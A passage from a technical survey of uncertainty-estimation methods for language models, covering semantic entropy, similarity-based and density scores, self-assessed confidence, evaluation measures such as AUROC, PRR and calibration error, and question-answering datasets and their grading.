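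Ten samples form 45 pairs, which require up to 90 judgements because the software checks each pair in both directions. The actual number is usually lower, since one answer can represent its whole cluster. The NLI model is also much smaller than the language model, so generating the ten answers takes most of the computation.

The calculation above counts samples, so it works with black-box models. Kuhn and colleagues' original version is white-box and adds up the model's probabilities for the strings in each cluster. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, so the entropy over strings is 0.94. Combining the two Paris answers gives two clusters with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

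Implementations can also differ in how they estimate the entropy from samples, so two papers may report different quantities as "semantic entropy". Vashurin and colleagues weight each cluster's log-probability by its share of the samples, whereas one formula in Kuhn and colleagues' paper gives every cluster equal weight. For clusters of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, equal weighting gives 1.24 instead of 0.95.

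The sampling temperature matters too, because higher temperatures make answers more varied but less accurate. On TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5. They noted that an earlier study had used 1.0 for ordinary entropy, which probably made that method look weaker than it is.

A small number of samples also makes the scores coarse. Five answers can form only seven patterns of cluster sizes, from five in one cluster to five separate clusters, so a score based on those sizes can take only seven values. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) found that in practice the useful distinction was mostly between complete agreement and any disagreement. They extracted a final number, a multiple-choice letter or a pass/fail result from each of five outputs and computed the entropy of these extracted answers. For such tasks, matching the extracted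 answers groups equivalent outputs as semantic clustering does, but without an NLI model.

Semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore describe its target as confabulations, meaning wrong answers that are also arbitrary (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). In one mathematics example from Liang and colleagues, a small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer across samples, so its semantic entropy was low, even though its hidden state showed signs of uncertainty.

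Long outputs cause a different problem. Two good summaries of an article seldom entail each other completely, because each contains details that the other leaves out. Every sample may then form its own cluster, which puts the entropy near its maximum regardless of how good the summaries are. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* adds that many of the models used for these comparisons were trained on short texts and are less reliable on long ones.

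### Scores from a similarity matrix

Lin and colleagues proposed a group of black-box scores that use degrees of similarity. For *K* samples, the software fills a *K* × *K* matrix *S* with the similarity of every pair. The similarity of two texts may be their Jaccard similarity (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both), an NLI model's probability of entailment, or 1 minus its probability of contradiction. Unrelated texts, which neither entail nor contradict each other, have low similarity by the entailment measure but high similarity by the contradiction measure.

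The number of semantic sets, or NumSet, counts the clusters, which gives 3 in the Einstein example. It takes only whole values and ignores the sizes of the clusters. It also assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which may not hold for an NLI model's judgements. The count is still informative. In Kuhn and colleagues' experiments with ten samples per TriviaQA question, the samples had on average 1.89 distinct meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

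The degree-matrix score, or Deg, averages all the entries of *S* and subtracts the result from 1:

*U* = 1 − (sum of all entries of *S*) / *K*².

The cluster of three answers contributes nine entries equal to 1, and the two single answers contribute one each, so the score is 1 − 11/25 = 0.56. The name comes from graph theory, where a point's degree is the total weight of its connections.

If each answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, this score equals VR multiplied by (1 − 1/*K*), which here is 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56. The two scores therefore rank prompts identically when they use the same similarity measure and number of samples. Lexical similarity uses the same calculation with a word-overlap measure. Differences between these methods in a benchmark come mainly from how they measure similarity.

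The sum of eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, or EigV, is a continuous version of the cluster count. It treats the answers as points in a graph, with similarities as the strengths of the links. Let *D* be the diagonal matrix containing the row totals of *S*, and *I* the identity matrix. The normalised Laplacian and the score are

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *S* *D*^(−1/2), and *U* = Σ max(0, 1 − *λ*ₖ),

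where *λ*ₖ are the eigenvalues of *L*. Every group of answers with no links to the others produces one eigenvalue of 0, which adds 1 to the score. When all similarities are 0 or 1 and the clusters are clean, the total equals the number of clusters, which is 3 here.

The advantage appears when answers partly agree. For example, being born in Munich entails being born in Bavaria, but the reverse does not hold. If the NLI model gives entailment a probability of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other, the average similarity is 0.5. This lowers EigV from 3 to 2.33 and the degree-matrix score from 0.56 to 0.52, while NumSet stays at 3.

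Eccentricity takes each answer's coordinates from the eigenvectors of the same matrix, which places similar answers close together, and measures how far the answers are from their centre. With the original 0-or-1 similarities and three eigenvectors, the three "Ulm" answers are each 0.37 from the centre and the other two are each 0.89 away. The overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which is 1.41 here.

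The distances also give each answer its own score, as do the rows of *S*. An "Ulm" answer has an average similarity of 0.6 to the five samples, and "Munich" has 0.2. NumSet and EigV give only one score for the whole prompt.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes two newer scores of this type. Kernel Language Entropy turns the graph into a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1 and computes their entropy, which is high when the graph has many separate clusters. LUQ, designed for long texts, averages the NLI model's entailment probabilities across pairs. Once the NLI model has compared the pairs, computing more scores from its results takes almost no extra work, so *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) combines several scores into one confidence score.

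### Weighting tokens and samples by relevance

SAR, short for "shifting attention to relevance", combines token probabilities with comparisons between samples. Its first part, TokenSAR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning. The software deletes each token in turn and measures how much the meaning of the text changes. It scales these changes to add up to 1 and uses them as weights *r*ᵢ:

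TokenSAR = −(*r*₁ ln *p*₁ + *r*₂ ln *p*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ln *p*ₙ).

If a model generates "He was born in Ulm" as five tokens, with a probability of 0.3 for "Ulm" and 0.95 for each of the others, the ordinary average of −ln *p* is 0.28. If "Ulm" has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.05 each, TokenSAR is 0.97. The weighting therefore prevents the predictable words in a sentence from hiding a doubtful answer, as they would in an ordinary average.

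The second part, SentenceSAR, raises the probability of a sample when other samples resemble it. For *K* samples with probabilities P(*y*ₖ), similarity *g* and an adjustable constant *t*, the score is

*U* = −(1/*K*) Σₖ ln[P(*y*ₖ) + (1/*t*) Σ *g*(*y*ⱼ, *y*ₖ) P(*y*ⱼ)],

where the inner sum covers every other sample *j*. If *g* is 1 within a cluster and 0 outside it, and *t* is 1, the expression in square brackets is the total probability of the sample's cluster. The formula then becomes the version of semantic entropy that Vashurin and colleagues use. SentenceSAR is thus a form of semantic entropy that allows for partial similarity.

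The full SAR method replaces each P(*y*ₖ) with exp(−TokenSAR). It requires token probabilities, several samples and a similarity model, which must also compare the text with and without each token. This makes it one of the more compute-intensive methods for long outputs. An error that the model repeats across samples can still receive a low uncertainty score.

### Perturbing chosen tokens

Huang and colleagues developed a way to vary a model's output without sampling a whole answer each time. Their method picks one position in the output, replaces the token there with other likely tokens, and has the model continue from each replacement. It then compares the resulting texts using VR or VRO. In their example, the question is how long the Roman Empire lasted, and replacing the word "over" changes the answer from a specific figure to "lasted for centuries".

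They tried three rules for picking the position: the highest entropy, the lowest entropy, and the largest rise in entropy from the previous token. Using VR and VRO with each rule gives six methods. They used five outputs per prompt, the most that the five-token limit of OpenAI's interface allowed. This takes about as much computation as sampling five answers, although each continuation can reuse the text before the replaced token.

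These methods can exaggerate uncertainty because they give unlikely replacements the same weight as likely ones. If the model gives its chosen token a probability of 0.98, the alternatives share the remaining 0.02, yet their continuations contribute most of the variation. CCP avoids this by weighting each alternative by its probability. The choice of position can also make little difference when a model is nearly certain throughout. At least three quarters of Llama 2's tokens had almost zero entropy, which Huang and colleagues suggest may explain why picking high-entropy positions worked poorly for that model.

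### Distance from the training data

Density-based methods test whether a text resembles the examples used to fit the method. The software records the model's hidden state for each example and computes their average *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ*, which describes how the values vary together. For a new text with hidden state *h*, the Mahalanobis distance score is

*U* = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*).

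This is a squared distance adjusted for how much the data normally vary in each direction. In one dimension, if the data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, a new value of 6 scores 6²/4 = 9.

Robust density estimation first reduces the number of dimensions and limits the influence of outliers. Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a large general collection of text, so a text does not score highly just for being unusual in every respect. Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) combines a density score with a token-probability score by ranking outputs on both.

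Once fitted, density-based methods need no extra outputs and little computation. But they require suitable training examples and access to hidden states, which rules them out for most commercial models. They also detect unfamiliar text rather than errors, and a model can make mistakes on ordinary questions. Most of these methods did poorly in Vashurin and colleagues' tests, with HUQ as the main exception.

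### Asking the model

In the P(True) method, the model produces an answer and is then prompted to label that answer true or false. The uncertainty score is 1 minus the probability of the token "True". The method needs token probabilities and one short additional call. The black-box version repeats the second prompt several times and uses the share of "True" replies in place of that probability.

The P(True) prompt varies between studies. Kuhn and colleagues listed several sampled answers before asking about one of them, and included ten solved examples. Vashurin and colleagues describe the simpler version, which has just the answer and a request to verify it. The P(True) results in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

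Stated confidence is a black-box method in which the model writes its confidence as a number, such as 80%, or picks a phrase, such as "very likely", that the software converts to a number. Vashurin and colleagues tested prompts that ask for the answer and confidence together, and others that ask for the confidence in a second turn. Some prompts ask for several guesses, each with its own confidence, and one asks the model to reason before answering.

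With either method, a model that has learned something false may rate it as correct. Larger models seem to assess their own answers better. In Ou and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models did about 10% better than the smaller ones with both P(True) and stated confidence. Models also tend to overstate their confidence. This alone does not harm the ranking of outputs, but if a model reports 90% for nearly every answer, its scores barely distinguish one output from another.

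### Additions in recent comparisons

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, propose PRO, which uses several outputs but does not compare their meanings. The software generates ten outputs and keeps the *K* most probable, with probabilities *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂ ≥ … ≥ *p*_K. The score is

*U* = −ln *p*_K − Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *p*_K).

If the two outputs kept have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 1.15. If only the first is kept, the score is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, the negative log-likelihood of the most likely output.

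The formula gives a lower bound on the entropy over all possible outputs. Every output outside the top *K* has a probability of at most *p*_K, so each contributes at least −ln *p*_K per unit of probability. The formula adds this minimum to the exact contribution of the top *K*. The bound assumes the software has found the true top *K*, which ten attempts cannot guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues chose the cut-off for keeping an output by testing values on about 100 validation questions, so the method needs some graded data even though it involves no training. Without clustering, the method treats "Ulm" and "In Ulm" as different answers.

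Ou and colleagues also test several methods that the two older studies did not. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with further samples and averages the results, much as VRO does. BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's assessment of its own answer. Semantic Density estimates how closely other samples surround a particular answer in meaning, without clustering them. MARS replaces ordinary length normalisation with weights based on how much each token contributes to the meaning.

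The survey also covers semantic entropy probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. Once trained, a probe needs no repeated sampling, but it requires white-box access. CoT-UQ is meant for models that write out their reasoning, and it uses that reasoning along with the answer's token probabilities.

### Comparing costs

Labels such as "low cost" mean different things in different papers. Vashurin and colleagues rate the computation needed as high for semantic entropy, medium for P(True) and low for HUQ. Ou and colleagues rate the same three methods as medium, low and high. Ou and colleagues reserve "high" for methods that involve training, whereas Vashurin and colleagues list the need for training data separately.

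Ou and colleagues also rate the degree-matrix score as needing little compute when it uses word overlap, although it requires several samples. That rating makes sense only if the samples already exist, for instance because the system generates several answers anyway and picks the most common. Otherwise, sampling takes most of the compute, and the amount grows with output length. Ten answers of 4 tokens each total 40 tokens, whereas ten GSM8K solutions of average length total about 1,290.

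## How an uncertainty method is scored

After a benchmark run, every output has a quality grade and an uncertainty score. A scoring measure turns these pairs into a single number for the method. Several measures are common, and which of two methods scores better can depend on the measure.

For example, four outputs might have quality grades of 1, 0, 1 and 0, where 1 is good and 0 is bad, and uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The middle two are in the wrong order, because the bad second output has a lower uncertainty score than the good third one.

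### Correlation with quality

Spearman correlation measures how closely the ranking of outputs by quality agrees with their ranking by uncertainty, on a scale from −1 to 1. Good outputs should have low uncertainty, so a useful uncertainty score has a strongly negative correlation with quality. In the example, the correlation is −0.45.

Correlation works with any kind of grade, but Vashurin and colleagues object that it gives little idea of how much quality a user would gain by acting on the uncertainty scores. Tied grades also affect it. If two outputs are good, two are bad and all four have different uncertainty scores, even a perfect ordering has a correlation of −0.89 rather than −1.

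### AUROC and the precision–recall area

AUROC compares every bad output with every good one. In the example, the bad output has the higher uncertainty in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Only the order of the scores matters, so replacing 0.9 with 900 would not change the AUROC.

The precision–recall area treats bad outputs as the items to find. The outputs are listed from most to least uncertain, and at each bad output we calculate what share of the list so far is bad. The area is the average of these shares. In the example, the bad outputs come first and third, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and their average is 0.83.

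The two measures differ most when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are bad, and a method ranks 50 good outputs as more uncertain than all of them. AUROC is 0.95, because each bad output has a higher uncertainty score than 940 of the 990 good ones. The precision–recall area is only 0.10, which better reflects the work of a reviewer who must check 50 good outputs before finding a bad one.

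Precision–recall areas are hard to compare across datasets because the value for random guessing is roughly the share of bad outputs, which varies. When Vashurin and colleagues scored individual factual claims, claim-conditioned probability had a precision–recall area of 0.46 for English biographies by Mistral 7B and 0.80 for Russian ones by another model. However, 59% of the Russian claims were unsupported, compared with 21% of the English ones, and AUROC was lower for Russian, at 0.67 against 0.74.

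### What a quality threshold does

AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve need a yes-or-no grade for each output. Many graders give a number between 0 and 1, so researchers pick a threshold and count every output graded below it as bad.

The choice of quality threshold can reverse a comparison between two uncertainty methods. For example, if three answers have quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, method A might rank them 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 from least to most uncertain, and method B might rank them 0.5, 0.9, 0.1. If answers below 0.3 count as bad, only the worst answer is bad, and AUROC is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. If the threshold is 0.7, the middle answer is bad too, and AUROC is 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

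The ranking of uncertainty scores also changes with the correctness threshold on real data. In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested six scores for GPT-3.5 on 11,322 TriviaQA questions, varying the ROUGE-L threshold at which an answer counted as correct. Negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other scores at thresholds below 0.2 and better than all of them above 0.8. They found no principled way to choose between these settings. Vashurin and colleagues add that different papers have used different thresholds, so their AUROC figures are not comparable.

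Huang, Li and colleagues propose the rank-calibration error, which needs no threshold. Average quality should fall as uncertainty rises, so an output among the 10% with the lowest uncertainty should also be among the 10% with the highest expected quality. The error is the average gap between an output's percentiles in these two rankings. It does not depend on how steeply quality falls, so a score can have an error of zero even if the outputs with the lowest uncertainty are only slightly better than those with the highest. Such a score would be almost useless for selective prediction.

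### Rejection curves and PRR

A rejection curve shows how average quality changes as a user discards the most uncertain outputs. It works with any numerical grade. In the example, the average quality is 0.50 with all four outputs, 0.67 after one rejection, 0.50 after two and 1 after three. The average of these four points, used as the area under the curve, is 0.67.

The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, compares this area with two others. Rejecting outputs at random leaves the average quality at 0.50 throughout. A perfect ordering, or oracle, rejects both bad outputs first, which gives 0.50, 0.67, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.79. Then

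PRR = (area for the method − area for random) / (area for the oracle − area for random) = (0.67 − 0.50) / (0.79 − 0.50) = 0.59.

A perfect ordering has a PRR of 1, and random rejection has a PRR of 0. A negative value means that rejecting the most uncertain outputs is worse than rejecting at random.

Few users would reject nearly all of a model's outputs, so a benchmark may stop the curve early. If the curve includes only the points after zero, one and two rejections, the areas are 0.56 for the method, 0.50 for random rejection and 0.72 for the oracle, and PRR falls to 0.25.

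The result tables in Vashurin and colleagues' paper report "PRR 50%", which covers rejections only up to half of the outputs. The calculation is in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area*, part of the software behind the benchmark. For *n* outputs, the code averages the curve after 0 to *n*/2 − 1 rejections and leaves out the point at exactly half. With four outputs, it uses only the points after zero and one rejection. The method matches the oracle at both, so the code gives a PRR of 1 instead of 0.25. With 2,000 outputs, the code averages 1,000 points, so including the omitted point would make no practical difference.

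LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ue_metric* computes the random baseline by averaging the area over 1,000 random orderings. It also rescales the quality grades to run from 0 to 1, which does not change the ratio.

Stopping at 50% also changes which mistakes count. On the full curve, the output with the lowest uncertainty remains until the end, so an error in that output lowers every point. PRR 50% never rejects the most certain half of outputs, so their order within that half has no effect on the score. It is therefore a poor guide for a user who plans to accept only the safest 10%.

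### The risk–coverage area

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. If loss is 1 minus quality, this is the rejection curve turned upside down. The area under the curve in the example is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. A lower area is better.

The risk–coverage area lacks PRR's scaling, so it depends heavily on how good the model is. Over a large dataset, a model that is right half the time has an area of about 0.15 even if its uncertainty scores order the answers perfectly. A model that is right 95% of the time has a lower, and so better, area of 0.05 even if its scores are random. Huang, Li and colleagues make the same criticism of a related measure based on accuracy. The risk–coverage area is suitable for choosing between complete systems, where a more accurate model should count as better, but it can mislead when used to compare uncertainty methods across models.

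### Calibration error and the Brier score

The measures so far use only the order of the scores. Calibration measures use the scores' values, so they need confidence scores between 0 and 1. Subtracting each uncertainty score in the example from 1 gives confidences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), outputs are grouped into bins by confidence. ECE is the average gap between a bin's average confidence and its share of correct outputs, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin. For example, if two bins divided at 0.5 hold the same number of outputs, with average confidences of 0.80 and 0.25, and half the outputs in each are correct, the gaps are 0.30 and 0.25 and ECE is 0.275.

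The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the number of bins. A single bin would give an ECE of 0.025, because overconfidence in some outputs cancels underconfidence in others. Twenty bins, the default in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece*, put each output in its own bin and give an ECE of 0.375. That code accepts only yes-or-no grades.

The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better. In the example it is (0.1² + 0.7² + 0.6² + 0.1²)/4 = 0.22, while giving every output a confidence of 0.5 would give 0.25. The expected score is lowest when each confidence equals the true probability of being correct, so the measure rewards both calibration and the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

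| Measure | Needs a yes-or-no grade | Needs scores from 0 to 1 | Value in the example | Value for an uninformative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | No | No | −0.45 | 0 |
| AUROC | Yes | No | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Precision–recall area | Yes | No | 0.83 | About the share of bad outputs |
| PRR, full curve | No | No | 0.57 | 0 |
| PRR, up to half rejected | No | No | 0.25 | 0 |
| Risk–coverage area | No | No | 0.33 | The average loss, here 0.5 |
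| ECE, 20 bins | Yes | Yes | 0.375 | Can be 0 |
| Brier score | Usually | Yes | 0.22 | 0.25 if every confidence is 0.5 |

A score can rank outputs perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right, and a method gives every right answer a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. Its AUROC is 1, but a user who relies on these confidences will expect about 98 right answers and get 50. A second method that gives all 100 answers a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on average but does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The second method has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.25 against 0.48, although the first is far more useful for selective prediction.

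Researchers tend to test calibration and ranking on different families of methods. In the survey by Ou and colleagues, all the Bayesian methods have calibration results, while most sampling-based methods have results only for ranking. Their own experiments use seven measures of ranking, calibration and the coverage of answer sets.

### Turning uncertainty scores into confidence

The first method in that example needs only a better scale, and one can learn from some graded outputs that 0.99 should mean "right" and 0.98 "wrong". Vashurin and colleagues compare four ways to convert raw uncertainty into a confidence score, each fitted on a calibration set of outputs from the training data.

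For example, five calibration outputs might have uncertainties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 and quality grades of 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. A new output has an uncertainty of 2.

Linear scaling maps the lowest calibration uncertainty to a confidence of 1 and the highest to 0, so the new output gets (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. One extremely high uncertainty can push all the other confidence scores towards 1. Quantile scaling uses 1 minus the share of calibration outputs with the same or lower uncertainty, which gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. It always places the middle of the calibration set near 0.5, whether the model is usually right or usually wrong. Neither method uses the quality grades, so neither can reliably produce calibrated confidence.

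The other two methods, which Vashurin and colleagues call performance-calibrated confidence, use the grades. The binned version divides the calibration set into bins by uncertainty and reports the average quality in the bin that matches the new output's uncertainty. If one bin covers the uncertainties 2 and 3, the new output gets 0.5. The isotonic version fits a curve that must fall as uncertainty rises. Where the grades rise with uncertainty, as they do between 2 and 3, it averages them. It then joins the resulting points with sloping lines so that confidence keeps falling.

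Linear and quantile scaling preserve the order of the outputs, apart from some ties. For example, linear scaling gives a confidence of 0 to every output more uncertain than any in the calibration set. Binning creates ties within each bin and can reverse the order between bins, because a bin with higher uncertainty may happen to have better outputs. Isotonic fitting keeps the order.

The changes in PRR fit this account. Linear and quantile scaling changed PRR by at most 0.002 for any uncertainty method. With isotonic fitting, the largest loss was 0.031 and nearly all the other changes were 0.001 or less. Binning lowered PRR by 0.375 for the number of semantic sets and raised it by 0.784 for P(True). This large gain suggests that P(True) often ranked the outputs backwards and that binning used the grades to reverse the order. The improvement comes from the calibration data, so it is not evidence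 that P(True) worked.

Vashurin and colleagues measured calibration as the mean squared error between confidence and the AlignScore grade. This measure extends the Brier score to grades between 0 and 1. Binned and isotonic confidence had clearly lower error than linear and quantile scaling for almost every uncertainty method. They recommend the isotonic version because it improves calibration without harming the ranking.

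That calibration result combines all the datasets, so it is hard to interpret for any one task. The average AlignScore was between 0.03 and 0.07 on XSum and above 0.8 on translation. A confidence score could therefore have a fairly low calibration error by being low for summaries and high for translations, even if it were no higher for good translations than for bad ones.

### Testing calibration against known probabilities

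A real question usually has only one recorded outcome, so its true probability is unknown. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating cases from fixed rules, which determine an exact probability for each case. Models must predict whether a journal will accept a paper, whether a company will default on its debt, or whether an AI worker has leaked a secret.

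In the leak scenario, the worker files a report under a name made of 16 random letters. Half the time, it replaces one of them with a secret letter, at a position that depends on the type of report. An auditor knows only that the secret letter is one of *m* possibilities. If the letter at the relevant position is among them, either the worker leaked the secret or a random letter happened to match, which has a probability of *m*/26. Because leaking and not leaking are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a leak is

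1 / (1 + *m*/26) = 26 / (26 + *m*).

With eight possibilities, this is 0.765. If the letter is not among them, the probability is zero. The other two scenarios use more factors but work in the same way. The model gets some of the facts that determine the outcome, and the benchmark adds up the probabilities of every hidden state that fits those facts.

Each model reads a short memo of the visible facts, along with example memos and their outcomes, and reports a probability. The benchmark measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of this probability from the true one. Among 16 models given 25 examples, GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence for paper acceptance and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the other two scenarios. More examples did not always help. On paper acceptance, going from no examples to 50 reduced the divergence of Jev, a model built to output probabilities, from 0.248 to 0.203, but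 raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411.

Because Dai and colleagues knew the true probabilities, they could also test a calibration measure. They chose multicalibration error, the largest gap between predictions and outcomes across subgroups and probability bins. Even when they used the true probabilities as the predictions, the estimated error was above zero at every sample size they tried. Outcomes vary by chance, and taking absolute gaps turns this variation into apparent miscalibration.

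About 24% of the benchmark's simulated papers are accepted, so a model that always predicts a 24% chance of acceptance is calibrated overall, but it is nearly useless because it cannot separate strong papers from weak ones. KL divergence penalises such a model.

ProbabilityBench tests how well models predict events from short, formulaic memos, whereas the benchmarks for the four tasks test estimates of how likely a model's own answer is to be good. Its rankings of models may therefore not hold for those tasks. But the problem with estimating calibration error from a limited sample applies to any benchmark that averages absolute gaps.

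### Sampling error

If a bin holds 100 answers and each has a 70% chance of being right, the observed share of right answers will differ from 70% by about 3.7 percentage points on average. With 20 answers, the average gap is about 8 points. Even a perfectly calibrated score would therefore have an ECE of about 0.04 with bins of 100 such answers, or 0.08 with bins of 20, so small differences in ECE mean little unless the bins are large.

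For AUROC, the number of bad outputs often matters more than the size of the dataset. With *b* bad and *g* good outputs, the standard error of AUROC for a random score without ties is

√((*b* + *g* + 1) / (12*bg*)).

With 10 bad outputs and 990 good ones, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.18. Adding 9,000 good outputs leaves it at ±0.18, while 100 bad and 900 good outputs give ±0.06. Margins for informative scores are usually somewhat smaller but follow the same pattern. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, so the same dataset becomes less able to separate uncertainty methods. A small dataset such as HumanEval may have this problem from the start.

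If another language model assigns the grades, they add variation of their own. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* that with a single model as grader, the standard deviation of the performance estimate could reach 0.04, a 95% margin of about ±0.08. Averaging across four different graders roughly halved the standard deviation.

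Two methods with overlapping margins of error may still differ reliably if they scored the same outputs. An unusually easy or hard sample tends to affect both methods, and this shared error cancels in the difference between their scores. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03. The 95% margin on the difference is ±0.08 if the methods scored separate samples, but ±0.04 if they scored the same outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. A difference of 0.05 would be detectable only in the second case.

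A paired bootstrap is the usual way to estimate how much the difference between two methods' scores would vary from sample to sample. The software draws a new sample of the same size from the benchmark's outputs, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference between the two methods' scores on that sample. It repeats this a thousand times and measures the spread of the differences.

Some published comparisons lack this pairing. In Vashurin and colleagues' black-box tests, the methods based on stated confidence used different prompts from the other methods, so the answers could also differ. A gap in PRR may partly reflect that difference in answers.

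### Averaging over datasets

A benchmark with several datasets needs a rule for combining them. The two simplest are to average the PRR values or to rank the methods on each dataset and average the ranks. For question answering with Stable LM 2 12B, these rules name different winners:

| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K | Mean PRR | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 8.88 |
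| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 7.38 |
| Lexical similarity, ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6.25 |

Lexical similarity has the best mean rank of the 28 methods Vashurin and colleagues tested with this model. It beats sequence probability on three of the four datasets, but sequence probability's lead on MMLU roughly offsets those losses in mean PRR. This is possible because mean PRR reflects the size of each lead, while mean rank depends only on how many methods did better. The two methods differ in mean PRR by about 0.005, which is far too small to show that either is better overall.

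Another weakness of ranks is that they depend on which other methods are compared. Rényi divergence and Fisher–Rao distance did badly overall, with mean PRRs of 0.06 and 0.08, but both beat lexical similarity on MMLU. Removing them from the table would improve lexical similarity's mean rank from 6.25 to 5.75 without changing its scores.

Ielanskyi and colleagues suggest comparing methods by Elo rating, a system from chess. Each combination of model and dataset is a game between two methods, and the one with the better result wins. A method with a 400-point lead is about ten times as likely to win the next game as to lose it. Elo can combine studies whose tasks only partly overlap, which is hard to do with mean rank. But like ranks, it treats a win by 0.001 the same as a win by 0.2.

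Averaging results across datasets also implicitly sets how much each task counts. For summarisation and translation, Vashurin and colleagues average six results, two graders for each of three datasets. Two of the datasets are for translation, so translation has twice the weight of summarisation in the mean. Averaging within each task first would give the tasks equal weight. For one particular use, the results on the most similar dataset are more useful than the average.

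## Question answering: datasets and the grading of answers

Researchers test uncertainty methods on question answering more than on any other task. Short answers are easier to grade than other outputs, but grading errors are still common enough to change which method looks best. Some errors come from the grader, and others from badly written questions or wrong reference answers.

### What the datasets ask

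The table shows a typical question from each dataset, shortened in some cases.

| Type | Dataset | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fact | TriviaQA | Which Scottish football team plays home games at Easter Road? | Hibernian |
| Conversation | CoQA | Who had a birthday? How old would she be? | Jessica; 80 |
| Web search | WikiQA | How are glacier caves formed? | A sentence from Wikipedia |
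| Long explanation | ELI5 | How do jellyfish function without a brain? | A paragraph |
| Multiple choice | MMLU | If you throw a ball downwards, is its acceleration just after release equal to, more than or less than 9.8 m/s², or does it depend on the speed of the throw? | The letter for "equal to" |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K | Natalia sold 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell altogether? | 72 |

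Studies of grading use several other datasets. NQ-Open consists of questions that people typed into Google, and HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. SQuAD questions are about a passage, although some studies withhold the passage. SimpleQA, released by OpenAI in 2024, consists of short factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

These datasets differ widely in difficulty. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues hand-checked 900 answers from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. About 70% of the answers on TriviaQA and 69% on TruthfulQA were free of factual errors, but only 28% on HotpotQA were. Whether the model is given a passage containing the answer matters even more. Ielanskyi and colleagues supplied the passage, and Llama 3 8B answered 94% of SQuAD's answerable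 questions correctly. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) withheld it, and the similar Llama 3.1 8B answered 25% correctly.

GSM8K and MMLU are saturated. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports that by January 2025 leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K and above 90% on MMLU. Strong models therefore make few of the mistakes needed to compare uncertainty methods.

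Whether a model repeats the misconceptions in TruthfulQA depends heavily on its training data. Ielanskyi and colleagues left the dataset out of their overall results because they could not say what kind of uncertainty its wrong answers reflect.

### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference, usually after software has converted both to lower case and removed punctuation and articles. This works for multiple-choice letters in MMLU and numerical answers in GSM8K. For short facts, it depends on a good list of alternative answers. TriviaQA supplies such lists, so a grader can accept "C Dickens" as well as "Charles Dickens".

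Word-overlap graders give partial credit. Precision is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The version of F1 used with SQuAD counts shared words in any order, whereas ROUGE-L, described earlier, counts only those that appear in the same order in both texts.

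These graders can mark a correct answer wrong because it includes an explanation. In one example from *The Illusion of Progress*, the question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". The model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One of its twelve words matches the reference, so precision is 1/12, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.15. Many studies count an answer as wrong if its ROUGE-L is below 0.3 or 0.5.

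When the reference is a single word, a correct answer of *n* words has an F1 of 2/(*n* + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, every correct answer of six or more words counts as wrong.

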